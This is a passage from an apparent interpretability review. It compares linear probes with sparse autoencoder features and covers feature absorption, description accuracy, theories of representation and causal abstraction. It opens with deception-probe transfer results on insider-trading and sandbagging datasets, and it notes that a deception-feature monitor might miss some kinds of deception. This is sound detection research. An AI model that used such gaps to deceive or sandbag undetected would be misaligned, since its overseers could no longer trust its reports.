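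They then kept the role-play labels but restricted the probe to 8 to 15 of the 100 directions, chosen using labels from the dataset they wanted to transfer to. This raised the AUROC by 0.22 and 0.23 on the two harder datasets. The role-play examples were therefore compatible with a probe that worked well elsewhere, but ordinary training selected a different one. The useful directions varied by dataset, and only five appeared in more than one selection, so this isn't evidence for one universal direction of deception.

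Without labels from the new datasets to guide the choice, selecting the directions that the original probe weighted most heavily did not help. Yoo and Skapars had more success when a language model described each direction from example texts and judged whether it would apply to other kinds of deception. Using the 19 highest-rated directions closed 78% of the gap on the harder insider-trading dataset, but only 25% on sandbagging.

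## Do features found without labels match concepts more closely?

A probe can detect only a concept that someone has named, and training fits it to whatever separates the examples that person collected. Features found without labels avoid these limits because nobody specifies what they should separate. Researchers hope that these features reflect the network's own categories rather than the experimenter's. The features might also reveal categories that no researcher would have thought to test. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, contrast this advantage with methods that rely on a fixed list of concepts.

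People apply human concepts after training, when they name the features. A feature may therefore fail to match its concept, either because training favoured a direction that matches no simple category or because the name fits only part of what the feature responds to.

### What training rewards

A standard sparse autoencoder, the small network that rewrites an activation h as a few entries z from a large dictionary, minimises

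L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|.

The first term is the error in the reconstruction ĥ, and the second is the sparsity penalty, with weight λ. Another common version, the Top-K autoencoder, has no penalty but keeps only the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero.

Neither version refers to concepts, so researchers are assuming that the network's categories also give the most compact description of its activations. This assumption can fail even if the network does have neat categories. Feature absorption, discussed below, is an example.

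### How a feature gets its name

A dictionary may contain tens of thousands of features or more, so language models usually write the descriptions:

1. Researchers run the network on a large collection of texts and record where the feature is active.
2. A language model reads the passages with the strongest activations and writes a short description, such as "legal clauses".
3. A second language model receives the description and some text, and predicts the feature's activation on each token. The correlation between predicted and actual activations is the description's score.

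Feldhus and Kopf report that when researchers first generated and scored descriptions on a large scale, for the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 descriptions scored 0.8 or more. Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which can make them hard to describe. A low score can also mean that the description was good but a second model predicted the neuron's activity badly from it.

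The second step covers only part of the extension. Suppose a feature has the description "coffee", and 200 of 10,000 passages mention coffee:

| Activation of the feature | Passages that mention coffee | Other passages |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 40 | 0 |
| Weak | 80 | 60 |
| None | 80 | 9,740 |

*Precision* is the share of passages activating the feature that mention coffee, which is 120 of 180, or 67%. *Recall* is the share of coffee passages that activate the feature, which is 120 of 200, or 60%. Someone who reads only the 40 passages with the strongest activations would think the feature matches coffee perfectly. Checking weaker activations would reveal the 60 passages that activate the feature but don't mention coffee. The 80 coffee passages that don't activate it are harder to find, because a random sample of 100 passages would contain fewer than one of them on average.

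*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) estimates recall without relying on a feature's description. Tian, Tian and Hu gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature and had it write ten similar ones. The feature's *sensitivity* is the share of new passages that activate it. In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma-2-2B, 82 of the 1,347 features whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Poor imitations probably don't explain these low scores, because people rated 79% of the new passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it.

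Most of the well-described features passed this test, but the test is lenient. A feature active only on words starting with a lowercase "l" could have a sensitivity of 1, because the new passages would contain lowercase words too, but its recall for "starts with L" would still be low. Tian and colleagues also had to exclude 79% of the features in the largest dictionaries, mainly because those features were too rare or were inactive on shortened versions of their own examples.

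### One neuron, three descriptions

An older result shows that a neuron's description can depend heavily on the texts used to find it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues examined neurons in the last layer of BERT, a 2018 language model. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 was most active on ones about the meaning of a song. Among sentences from Wikipedia, it was most active on historical events introduced by a date, and in novels, on characters taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Across four datasets, the neurons they examined averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each.

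Random directions in BERT's activation space looked just as meaningful as individual neurons. Two annotators both found a pattern in the ten most strongly activating sentences for 80% of neurons and 82% of random directions, but in only 14% of randomly drawn sets of ten sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of BERT's activations. Similar sentences lie close together, so those at the far end of almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the group of sentences at the far end of a direction differs between datasets.

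The samples were small (25 neurons and 33 random directions), but the gap between 14% and about 80% is too large to be chance. A coherent set of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction is special to the network, unless random directions fail the same test. It is also weak evidence about how the feature behaves on other kinds of text.

### Coffee and coffins

Sparse autoencoders were meant to provide cleaner units than neurons. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) checked how well descriptions of autoencoder features predict the features' behaviour. They used public autoencoders for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 features per layer. They looked at which words activated a feature, and they also steered features by strengthening or weakening their contribution while the model continued a text.

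Some features did what their descriptions suggested. "Mentions of coffee and related terms", in layer 18, was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and its activation rose as sentences came closer to the subject. It did miss a few terms, such as "ristretto". With this feature strengthened, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Features for regret, for lists and for phrases like "would have" also behaved as described. Others did not:

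| Description | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| "references to coffee" | Active on the token "coff", including in "coffin" |
| "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts" | Active on "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals" |
| "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" | Also active on the exposure of a photograph |
| "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | Inactive on "coffee" alone, active on "cup of poison" |
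| "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" | Active on about 97% of all tokens |

The problem in the first row is mainly the description. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed the "coff" feature in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature had a consistent role, and "words containing 'coff'" would have described it well. Finding a better description is harder for a feature that is active on nearly every token.

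Descriptions were also too coarse to distinguish features. Layer 18 had five features related to coffee, including one for cafés and one for coffee's cultural significance. Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to suit each description. The feature with the matching description responded most strongly for only two of the five groups of terms.

Steering also had surprising effects. Slightly strengthening a tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and only stronger steering changed it to tennis. Steering with a feature described as "pigeons and airborne topics" made the model give the American robin as its example of a bird.

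Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand and used one model and one family of autoencoders. Their study therefore shows that good and bad descriptions both occur, but not how common either is. Because some descriptions are bad, anyone who wants to rely on a particular feature has reason to test it individually.

### One concept, several features

One concept often corresponds to several features, especially in larger dictionaries. In *feature splitting*, one feature in a small dictionary corresponds to two or more in a larger one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one feature in Gemma-2-2B for tokens starting with lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L". Each feature alone has low recall for "starts with L", but someone who knows both can recover the concept by checking whether at least one is active.

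Splitting matters more if the network itself uses the general category. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of separate features for commas, periods and question marks, with none for punctuation in general. A single feature can also combine concepts that could occur separately. *Tree SAE* (2026) illustrates this with a feature for "red triangle" instead of separate features for "red" and "triangle".

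### Feature absorption

Chanin and colleagues also found a less visible problem, which they named *feature absorption*. A general feature is inactive on some cases it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. One Gemma feature looked like a detector for tokens starting with "S", but it was inactive on "short", which activated a separate feature for that word.

The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. Let p be the network's direction for "starts with S" and c its direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation for "sun" is then p, and the one for "short" is p + c. Compare a dictionary containing p and c with one containing p and the combined direction (p + c)/√2, which also has length 1:

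| Word | Entries for p and c | Sum | Entries for p and (p + c)/√2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| "short" | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both words perfectly, but the second has a smaller penalty for every value of λ. Its first feature is active on words that start with S, except "short". Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in an artificial dataset with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one occurred only together with another, absorption appeared in that pair but did not affect the other two features.

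They then checked that the "short" feature carried the missing information. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it was about five times as active on "short", so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Switching it off affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter far more than switching off any other feature. The effect disappeared when they first removed the part of the feature that lay along the probe's direction.

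Absorption occurred in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more frequent in larger and sparser ones. Changing the sparsity did not solve the problem. First-letter features tended to have high precision and low recall in very sparse autoencoders, and low precision and high recall in less sparse ones.

An absorbed feature is harder to fix by renaming than the "coff" feature, because an accurate name would have to list the exceptions, which nobody knows in advance. A monitor based on a general "deception" feature might miss the kinds of deception that have their own features.

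Later work has reduced absorption but not eliminated it. *C²R* (2026) attributes both splitting and absorption to a sparsity penalty that treats each input separately, so nothing encourages the dictionary to represent a concept the same way across inputs. Its modified training significantly reduces both problems without worsening reconstruction. Matryoshka autoencoders, another proposed remedy, nest small dictionaries inside larger ones to preserve general features. But Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew in all seven designs they tested, including the Matryoshka design. For image models, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that features provide a basis for sensible hierarchies of general and specific concepts, but that good hierarchies are still hard to obtain.

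Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, analyse the reverse error, which they also call absorption: specific features disappear into a general one. Suppose an activation contains k kinds of fruit. Each contributes a shared "fruit" direction of length 1 and an individual direction of length α, all at right angles, and every active entry costs λ. Then

- one entry per fruit costs λk and leaves no error, and
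- a single "fruit" entry costs λ and leaves an error of α²k.

The single entry gives a lower loss when λ > α²k/(k − 1). With α = 0.5, this threshold is 0.5 for two fruits and 0.33 for four. At λ = 0.4, minimizing the loss would therefore mean recording two fruits individually but merging four into "fruit".

Autoencoders trained on artificial data switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. The evidence from a real model, Pythia-160m, is less direct. Zhang and colleagues replaced their preregistered measure because it mostly reflected the number of words in a family. But the new measure gave similar results on word families they had set aside.

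### A test with four known concepts

Most of these studies examine one concept at a time. Mueller and colleagues tested whether autoencoders separate several known concepts, using the same generated sentences as for their probes. The 382,459 training sentences vary in voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present tense, positive and about science. The researchers repeated some sentences more often to control the correlation between two of the concepts, then trained several kinds of autoencoder on the activations that the sentences produced in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

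Their main score is the mean correlation coefficient:

1. For each concept value, such as "positive", find the feature that correlates most strongly with it in the training data.
2. Compute that feature's correlation with the label on test sentences in which the concepts are unrelated.
3. Average these correlations over the values of each concept, and then over the concepts.

A score of 1 means every concept value has a feature that tracks it perfectly, apart from scale. A middling score is ambiguous, because a feature can correlate at 0.71 with a concept either by tracking it with moderate noise or by adding it to an unrelated, equally variable concept.

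Probes scored substantially higher than autoencoders until the correlation in the training data reached 0.9, where their performance dropped sharply. The main exception among the autoencoders was the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from differences between the activations of two sentences. Its score held steady even at a correlation of 1, though it was not necessarily high. The comparison isn't strict, because the sparse shift autoencoder used activations from the last layer while the others used a middle one.

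Further measures showed why the autoencoders scored lower. Most features were informative about only one concept, but each concept, even "positive" in simple generated sentences, was spread over many features. When Mueller and colleagues trained probes that could use only a limited number of features, performance generally levelled off at about ten, although it was still rising there for the standard autoencoder.

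They then steered the best feature for each concept value to five times its highest training activation. A probe on the last layer measured how the log-odds of every concept value changed. They defined

selectivity = (effect on the feature's own concept value) / (sum of its effects on values of the other concepts),

ignoring the direction of the effects. The table gives the averages for two levels of correlation in the training data:

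| Autoencoder | Pythia, 0.1 | Pythia, 0.9 | Gemma, 0.1 | Gemma, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

A "positive" feature can disturb eight values of other concepts. If its selectivity is 0.25, its average side effect is half as large as its intended effect. Some features did much better, with selectivities up to 1.29. Low correlation in the training data did not reliably help, so correlated examples can't fully explain the side effects.

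However, the features hardly interacted. When Mueller and colleagues steered two at once, the effect was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects (R² of at least 0.98). But effects can add up this way even when each feature changes more than one concept. For example, if one feature raises "positive" by 2 and "science" by 1, and another raises them by 1 and 2, steering both raises each by 3.

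These experiments used simple sentences and strong steering, and measured the effects with a probe rather than by having people read the model's output. The features that best detect a concept may also differ from those that best control it. Choosing features by their estimated influence on the probe produced larger effects but slightly lower selectivity.

### Probes and features compared

When researchers know which concept they want and have good labels, the evidence favours probes. Probes beat autoencoders in most of Mueller and colleagues' tests, and none of the public autoencoders that Chanin and colleagues examined had a first-letter feature that matched a linear probe. Both comparisons scored probes and autoencoder features against the kind of label the probes were trained on. This gives probes an advantage, but someone who wants to detect a known concept is in the same situation.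 Mueller and colleagues steered only with autoencoder features, so their results don't show whether probes would be better for steering.

Features have the advantage when the concept is unknown or the labelled examples are badly confounded. Researchers can find a feature for "would have" phrases without first suspecting that the network represents them. Training on varied text can also break up correlations that are strong in a small dataset. In one of Mueller and colleagues' experiments, past tense and passive voice were correlated in the generated sentences. Public autoencoders trained on ordinary text recovered past tense far better than autoencoders trained on these sentences.

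Finding a feature for a particular concept still takes labels or a description. Mueller and colleagues used labels to choose the best feature for each concept, and Chanin and colleagues used a probe to find the first-letter features and their gaps. If the labels for truth and obedience match on every example, researchers can't use those examples to choose between a feature for truth and one for obedience, just as they can't use them to train a probe to track one rather than the other. But a dictionary may at least contain a separate feature for each concept, in which case researchers can notice the ambiguity and look for examples on which the two features differ.

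## Does the network use the feature as the concept?

Even if a feature agrees with a concept on every available example, it may represent something else. Philosophers of mind have long debated the same problem for animals. When a fly passes a frog, some state inside the frog, R, makes its tongue snap. Bergman lists three plausible things R could represent: a fly, food, or a small, dark, moving object. In the frog's pond these go together, so R correlates equally well with all three. But when a BB pellet triggers R, the frog has made a mistake if R represents flies or food, but not if R represents small, dark, moving objects.

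*What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a blog post about interpretability, recommends two terms from philosophy. The *vehicle* is the thing inside an animal or network that represents something, and the *content* is what it represents. Interpretability researchers often use the word "feature" for both. For example, a direction in activation space is a vehicle, and deception is something it might represent. Probes and sparse autoencoders find candidate vehicles, but finding one doesn't establish what it represents.

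The view that R has no definite content seems hard to defend. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* discusses neurons that could represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot. People may disagree about which it is, but they are reluctant to say that there is no answer. If these neurons had no definite content, many states in the human brain would probably lack it too, which is hard to reconcile with cognitive science.

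### Causes, functions and users

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains why the simplest theory, that a state represents whatever causes it, cannot account for error. Suppose someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. The paper caused their "cat" state, so on this theory the state represents cats or crumpled paper, and the person has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because anything that could trigger the state by mistake becomes part of its content, which grows into a list joined by "or".

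A second theory explains what a state represents by its history. Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, where the function comes from evolution or learning. A heart, for example, has the function of pumping blood because past hearts were selected for pumping, and a damaged heart still has that function even if it can't pump. A state can likewise fail to indicate what it is supposed to, so it can represent something incorrectly.

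Dretske also saw that a state's history may not settle what it represents. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. Someone who holds a bar magnet above them can draw them up to where they die. The bacteria's magnets have then misrepresented where the sediment is if their function is to indicate low-oxygen sediment, but they have worked perfectly if their function is to indicate the local magnetic field. The history of selection can't settle which function they have, because the magnets indicated the sediment *by* indicating the field.

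On Ruth Millikan's theory, a state represents what it had to correspond to for the systems that use it to do their jobs. A frog's tongue feeds the frog only if it catches something edible, so the theory favours "food" over "small, dark, moving object" as what the frog's visual state represents, even though the frog's eyes respond to darkness and movement. The theory gives less reason to choose between "food" and "fly" if the frog has only ever eaten flies.

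Training is a neural network's closest equivalent of natural selection, and later layers use the activations. Like evolutionary history, training history can't always determine which concept a feature represents. If "true" and "widely believed" agree throughout the training data, training rewards a detector of either one equally.

Researchers can set a network's internal state to any value and rerun everything that follows, which they can't easily do with a frog. This can show that later layers use the state and how they use it, but it doesn't by itself show what the state represents. Switching on R would make the frog's tongue snap whether R represents flies, food or dark objects, so researchers also need inputs that fit some of these descriptions but not others.

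### Harding's three criteria

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turned these ideas into tests for language models. Under these tests, a pattern of activations represents a property if the activations carry information about it, the model uses that information to perform its task, and the activations could misrepresent the property. Harding treats these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete definition.

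In a made-up example of how the tests work, the language model BERT classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suspects that it treated the noun "waltzes" as a verb.

| Criterion | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Information | *Read*: train a probe for parts of speech | The probe predicts the labels of new words |
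| Use | *Ablate*: make the activation less informative about part of speech | BERT does worse on sentences it had judged correctly |
| Misrepresentation | *Correct*: change the activation so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun | BERT becomes more likely to accept the sentence |

Reading is the easiest of these. The information that activations h carry about a property Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

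where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows h. A probe's average loss can't be lower than H(Z | h), apart from sampling error. If Z has two equally likely values, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits.

Ablation is harder because researchers don't know how later layers use the information. An edit might disrupt one probe without affecting those layers. Harding therefore requires the edit to increase the uncertainty of every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for the later layers. In practice, researchers can train several probes and test the edit on each.

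The edit also has to leave other properties alone. Suppose BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children [MASK] at us" and gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". Researchers remove information about whether the nouns are singular or plural, and the difference disappears. This could happen because BERT used that information, or because the edit also scrambled the information about which noun is the subject. Researchers can guard against the second possibility by checking that probes for other properties, such as sentence structure, give nearly the same output as before.

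Finally, the output has to change in the expected way. If a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%, removing information about grammatical number should bring the two probabilities closer together. If the model switches to "was" with 99%, it may have got worse at its task, but this isn't evidence that it used number.

Researchers can't check every other property. Harding also accepts that if two properties are so correlated that researchers can't change one without the other, there may be no fact about which one the activations represent. Researchers can therefore face the frog's problem even with full access to the network.

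### Erasing a concept

The simplest way to ablate a concept is to remove its direction from the activation. If w is the direction, with length 1, the edited activation is

h′ = h − (w·h)w.

Take h = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8). The score w·h is 2, so h′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), and the new score is 0.

Now suppose a second concept has the direction v = (1, 0). The edit unintentionally lowers its score from 2 to 0.8. In general, erasing w changes the score on v by −(w·h)(v·w), where v·w is the cosine of the angle between the directions if both have length 1. Only perpendicular directions avoid this side effect. Klein's directions for restaurant service and food overlapped strongly, so erasing one would also remove much of the other.

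Removing one direction is often not enough, because a new probe may find the same concept along another. *Iterative null-space projection* trains a linear probe, removes its direction, and repeats this on what is left until linear probes fail. Harding points out that later layers might still recover the concept in a non-linear way, as non-linear probes sometimes can, and that each further removal risks damaging other concepts. The method also makes linear probes maximally uncertain about the concept, although testing whether the network uses it only requires making them less certain.

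If erasure makes a model worse at a task, its performance depended on something in the erased directions. Removing the same number of random directions for comparison helps rule out general damage. If erasure doesn't change performance, that is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the information, because it may have a backup elsewhere. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) adds that erasure can at best show whether a model uses a concept, not how the concept's different values lead to different outputs.

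### Steering and swapping in activations

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation:

h′ = h + αw.

If a larger α makes the model write more positive reviews, then w gives some control over sentiment, but the model might not normally use w. For example, a unit could be 0 for every possible input but have a strong connection to the word "coffee". Setting it to 10 would make the model write about coffee, even though the unit plays no part in the model's ordinary processing. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues make the general point that steering can push activations to values that no input produces, and that we may then learn how to control a network without learning how it works.

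Steering also disturbs other concepts in the same way as erasure. With the directions above, adding 5w raises the score on v by 3.

Swapping activations between runs avoids artificial values. Researchers run the network on a *source* input and store an activation. They then run it on a *base* input, replace the corresponding activation with the stored one, and let the network finish. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call this an *interchange intervention*, also known as activation patching. In the coffee example, swapping would correctly show no effect, because the unit would be 0 in both runs.

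A stored activation carries everything that the two inputs don't share. If the base is a short favourable review and the source a long unfavourable one, the swap may change both sentiment and length. Researchers can choose inputs that differ in one respect only, but this is difficult outside simple sentences. They can also swap only the part along one direction:

h′ = h_base + (w·h_source − w·h_base)w.

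Replacing the base's value along w with a source's value leaves perpendicular directions unchanged, but it still affects concepts whose directions overlap with w. The resulting combination of values may also be one that no input produces.

Harding also objects that using swaps to test representation requires assuming that the model represents the source correctly. In the "waltzes" example, researchers want to know what BERT would do if it classified this word as a noun. Copying an activation from another sentence shows what BERT would do if it classified "waltzes" the way it classified the word in that sentence, and that classification may also be wrong.

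### Causal abstraction

If a network uses an activation *as* a concept, each change to the activation should affect the output as the corresponding change to the concept would in an explanation of the task, so merely showing that the output changes is not enough. Causal abstraction makes this requirement precise. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses it to define when a network implements a given computation.

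Their example is a task that the psychologist David Premack introduced in 1983 and that researchers have since given to children, chimpanzees and pigeons. It asks whether two pairs are alike in being equal or unequal. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one matches. With inputs that are 0 or 1, a simple circuit solves it:

- B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0.
- B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, otherwise 0.
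- C = 1 ("yes") if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0 ("no").

The circuit is a causal abstraction of a network if

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. The symbols have the following meanings:

- L is the low-level model, here the network, and H is the high-level model, here the circuit.
- i is an intervention on the network, such as setting two of its units to chosen values, and L_i is the network with that intervention in place.
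- Run gives the values of all the variables once a model has finished computing.
- τ is the alignment map, which translates the network's values into the circuit's.
- ω translates an intervention on the network into one on the circuit, such as setting B₁ to 0.

To compute the left side, researchers intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. To compute the right side, they translate the intervention first and then run the circuit. If the two sides always agree, the circuit correctly predicts what the network does, both on ordinary inputs and under intervention.

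### A worked network

Geiger, Harding and Icard built a small network by hand to illustrate the definition. It uses the function ReLU(n), which is n if n is positive and 0 otherwise. The first hidden layer compares the members of each pair:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

For binary inputs, h₁ + h₂ is 0 if the first pair is equal and 1 if it is unequal, and h₃ + h₄ does the same for the second pair. The next layer compares the pairs:

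g₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), g₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), g₃ = h₁ + h₂, g₄ = h₃ + h₄.

The output is

y = ReLU(g₁ + g₂ − 0.99g₃ − 0.99g₄),

where y = 0 means "yes" and a positive y means "no". This gives the right answer in all four cases:

| First pair | Second pair | g₁, g₂, g₃, g₄ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Unequal | Equal | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | No |
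| Equal | Unequal | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | No |
| Unequal | Unequal | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | Yes |

With binary inputs, g₁ + g₂ would be enough. The other two terms matter if the inputs can take more values. If one pair differs by 1 and the other by 3, then g₁ + g₂ is 2, which would wrongly give "no". Subtracting 0.99 × 4 makes the total negative, so y is 0 and the answer is "yes".

The alignment map copies the inputs. It sets B₁ to 1 if h₁ = h₂, B₂ to 1 if h₃ = h₄, and C to 1 if y = 0. It ignores the four g units, which have no counterpart in the circuit.

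Now take the base input (1, 1, 1, 0), whose first pair is equal and whose second is unequal. The source input is (1, 0, 1, 1), whose first pair is unequal, giving h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0. Copying these two values into the run on the base input has the following effect:

| | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | g₁, g₂, g₃, g₄ | y | Network's answer | B₁, B₂ | Circuit's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | No | 1, 0 | No |
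| After the swap | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | Yes | 0, 0 | Yes |

Here i sets (h₁, h₂) to (1, 0), and ω(i) sets B₁ to 0. Both models' outputs change from "no" to "yes", as the equation requires. The first pair of the actual input is still equal, so after the swap h₁ and h₂ misrepresent it, which is why the network gives the wrong answer. This example therefore meets all three of Harding's criteria: the hidden units carry the information, the network uses it, and the units can misrepresent it.

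The alignment map has to leave out some combinations of values, such as h₁ = h₂ = 1, which no input produces. Suppose someone sets both units to 1 anyway while the second pair is unequal. The rule above would give B₁ = 1 because the units are equal, and the circuit would output "no". But the network processes h₁ + h₂ = 2 as a difference and outputs "yes". This isn't a counterexample, because the map covers only combinations that some input produces, but it shows how steering to unnatural values can give a misleading picture of what a network normally computes.

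### Interchange intervention accuracy

Real networks rarely match a simple circuit perfectly, so researchers measure how often they agree. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is

IIA = (swaps after which both models give the same answer) / (all swaps tested).

For each swap, the circuit's variable takes the value it would have for the same source input. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues applied this to a larger hand-built network, which compares triangles, squares and pentagons. It has 81 possible inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, or 531,441 if the two intermediate variables have separate sources. They confirmed in code that the network and the algorithm always agree, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 1.

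In the binary network, there are 16 inputs and therefore 256 combinations of base and source. Working through them for three possible locations of "the first pair is equal" gives these results:

| Units swapped | How well they predict whether the first pair is equal | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ | 100% | 1 |
| h₁ alone | 75% | 0.69 |
| g₃ alone | 100% | 0.63 |

A probe on g₃ would be perfect, since g₃ is 0 exactly when the first pair is equal. But the network doesn't use g₃ in the role that the circuit gives to B₁. Swapping g₃ produces the predicted answer less often than swapping h₁, even though h₁ is a worse predictor. Erasure would also be misleading about g₃, because fixing it at 0 never changes the network's answer on binary inputs, but setting it to 1 sometimes does.

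An IIA of 0.63 is only 0.13 above what swapping a unit with no influence on the output would score. Such a swap would score 0.5 because in half of the 256 combinations, the first pairs of base and source are both equal or both unequal, so the circuit predicts no change. The score also depends on the alignment map, and a perfect score means little if researchers allow arbitrarily complicated maps. IIA also can't distinguish between two concepts that predict the same effect for every swap.

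### Error or a different concept?

An IIA slightly below 1 raises the disjunction problem again. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that follows the circuit except for one unequal pair, which it processes as if it were equal. We could naturally say that the network misrepresents this pair. But the network also perfectly matches a second circuit, in which B₂ is 1 for all equal pairs and for that one unequal pair. On this second description, the network's internal state is always correct but represents a stranger property, much as the frog's R might represent "fly or pellet".

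Strictly speaking, the second circuit fits better. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest two reasons one might still prefer the first, simpler circuit. If a larger system treats the network's answer as an error and tends to correct it, the simpler circuit describes the behaviour that the corrections move the network towards. Simpler algorithms may also better predict what a network will do with new inputs. Both reasons go beyond the interventions already performed. Anyone who says that a feature is *wrong* about a case is giving a simpler concept priority over one that fits the data better.

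The second reason at least leads to a test. If a child uses the simple circuit to solve the task with shapes and faces, they should also solve it with arrows that point up or down, provided they can tell the arrows apart. If they fail, their internal state represented at most sameness within a limited domain.

### Separating use from decodability in trained networks

Recent experiments on trained networks confirm that a probe's score and the model's output can depend on different parts of the model. Palit and colleagues also ran the feature-removal test, described earlier for sentiment, on toxicity, truthfulness and reasoning. They separately removed the features that influenced only the probe's score, those that influenced only the most likely next token, and those that influenced both.

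The table gives the probe's average score after each removal, followed by how often the most likely next token changed:

| Model and concept | Original score | Score-only features removed | Token-only features removed | Shared features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3; 0% | 101.8; 100% | 36.5; 38% |
| Gemma-2-2B, truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8; 25% | 41.8; 100% | 2.9; 67% |
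| Llama-3.2-1B, toxicity | 0.43 | −0.10; 0% | 0.43; 100% | 0.67; 78% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, truthfulness | 0.11 | 0.11; 0% | 0.09; 100% | 0.08; 17% |

The researchers picked the token-only features for their influence on the next token, so it is unsurprising that removing them changed that token. It is more informative to look at how the token-only features affect the score and how the score-only features affect the token. In Gemma, removing the token-only features barely changed the toxicity score, and removing the score-only features cut that score by 60% without changing any tokens. The separation is weaker for truthfulness. Removing only the score-only features changed a quarter of Gemma's tokens, and in Llama it had no visible effect on the score.

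These results don't show that the models ignore toxicity or truth. Removing the score-only features left much of the toxicity score in Gemma intact, and the shared features affected both score and token. The result also depends on which output is tested. Palit and colleagues describe a report that quotes an abusive message and continues "The platform…", which the model might follow with "removed". That word could well depend on toxicity, since platforms seldom remove harmless messages, but many other next words would not. A stronger test would start, as in Harding and the circuit example, with a prediction of which outputs should change, and how, if the model uses the concept.

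Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, examined image classifiers that may rely on shortcuts. They trained ten models on a skin-cancer dataset, inserting a picture of a microscope lens into a different share of the melanoma images for each model, from 0 to 90%. The more often the lens accompanied melanoma in training, the more a model relied on it. The model with a 0% share never saw the lens, so it can't have learned to use the lens as a sign of melanoma.

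The researchers then tested this clean model on images in which the lens and melanoma were correlated, at levels from 0.30 to 0.94. Linear probes assigned the lens up to 12% of the total importance shared by nine artifacts and nine diagnoses in the last two layers. This result probably depends partly on the test images, because those layers contain information about melanoma, and melanoma predicts the lens in those images.

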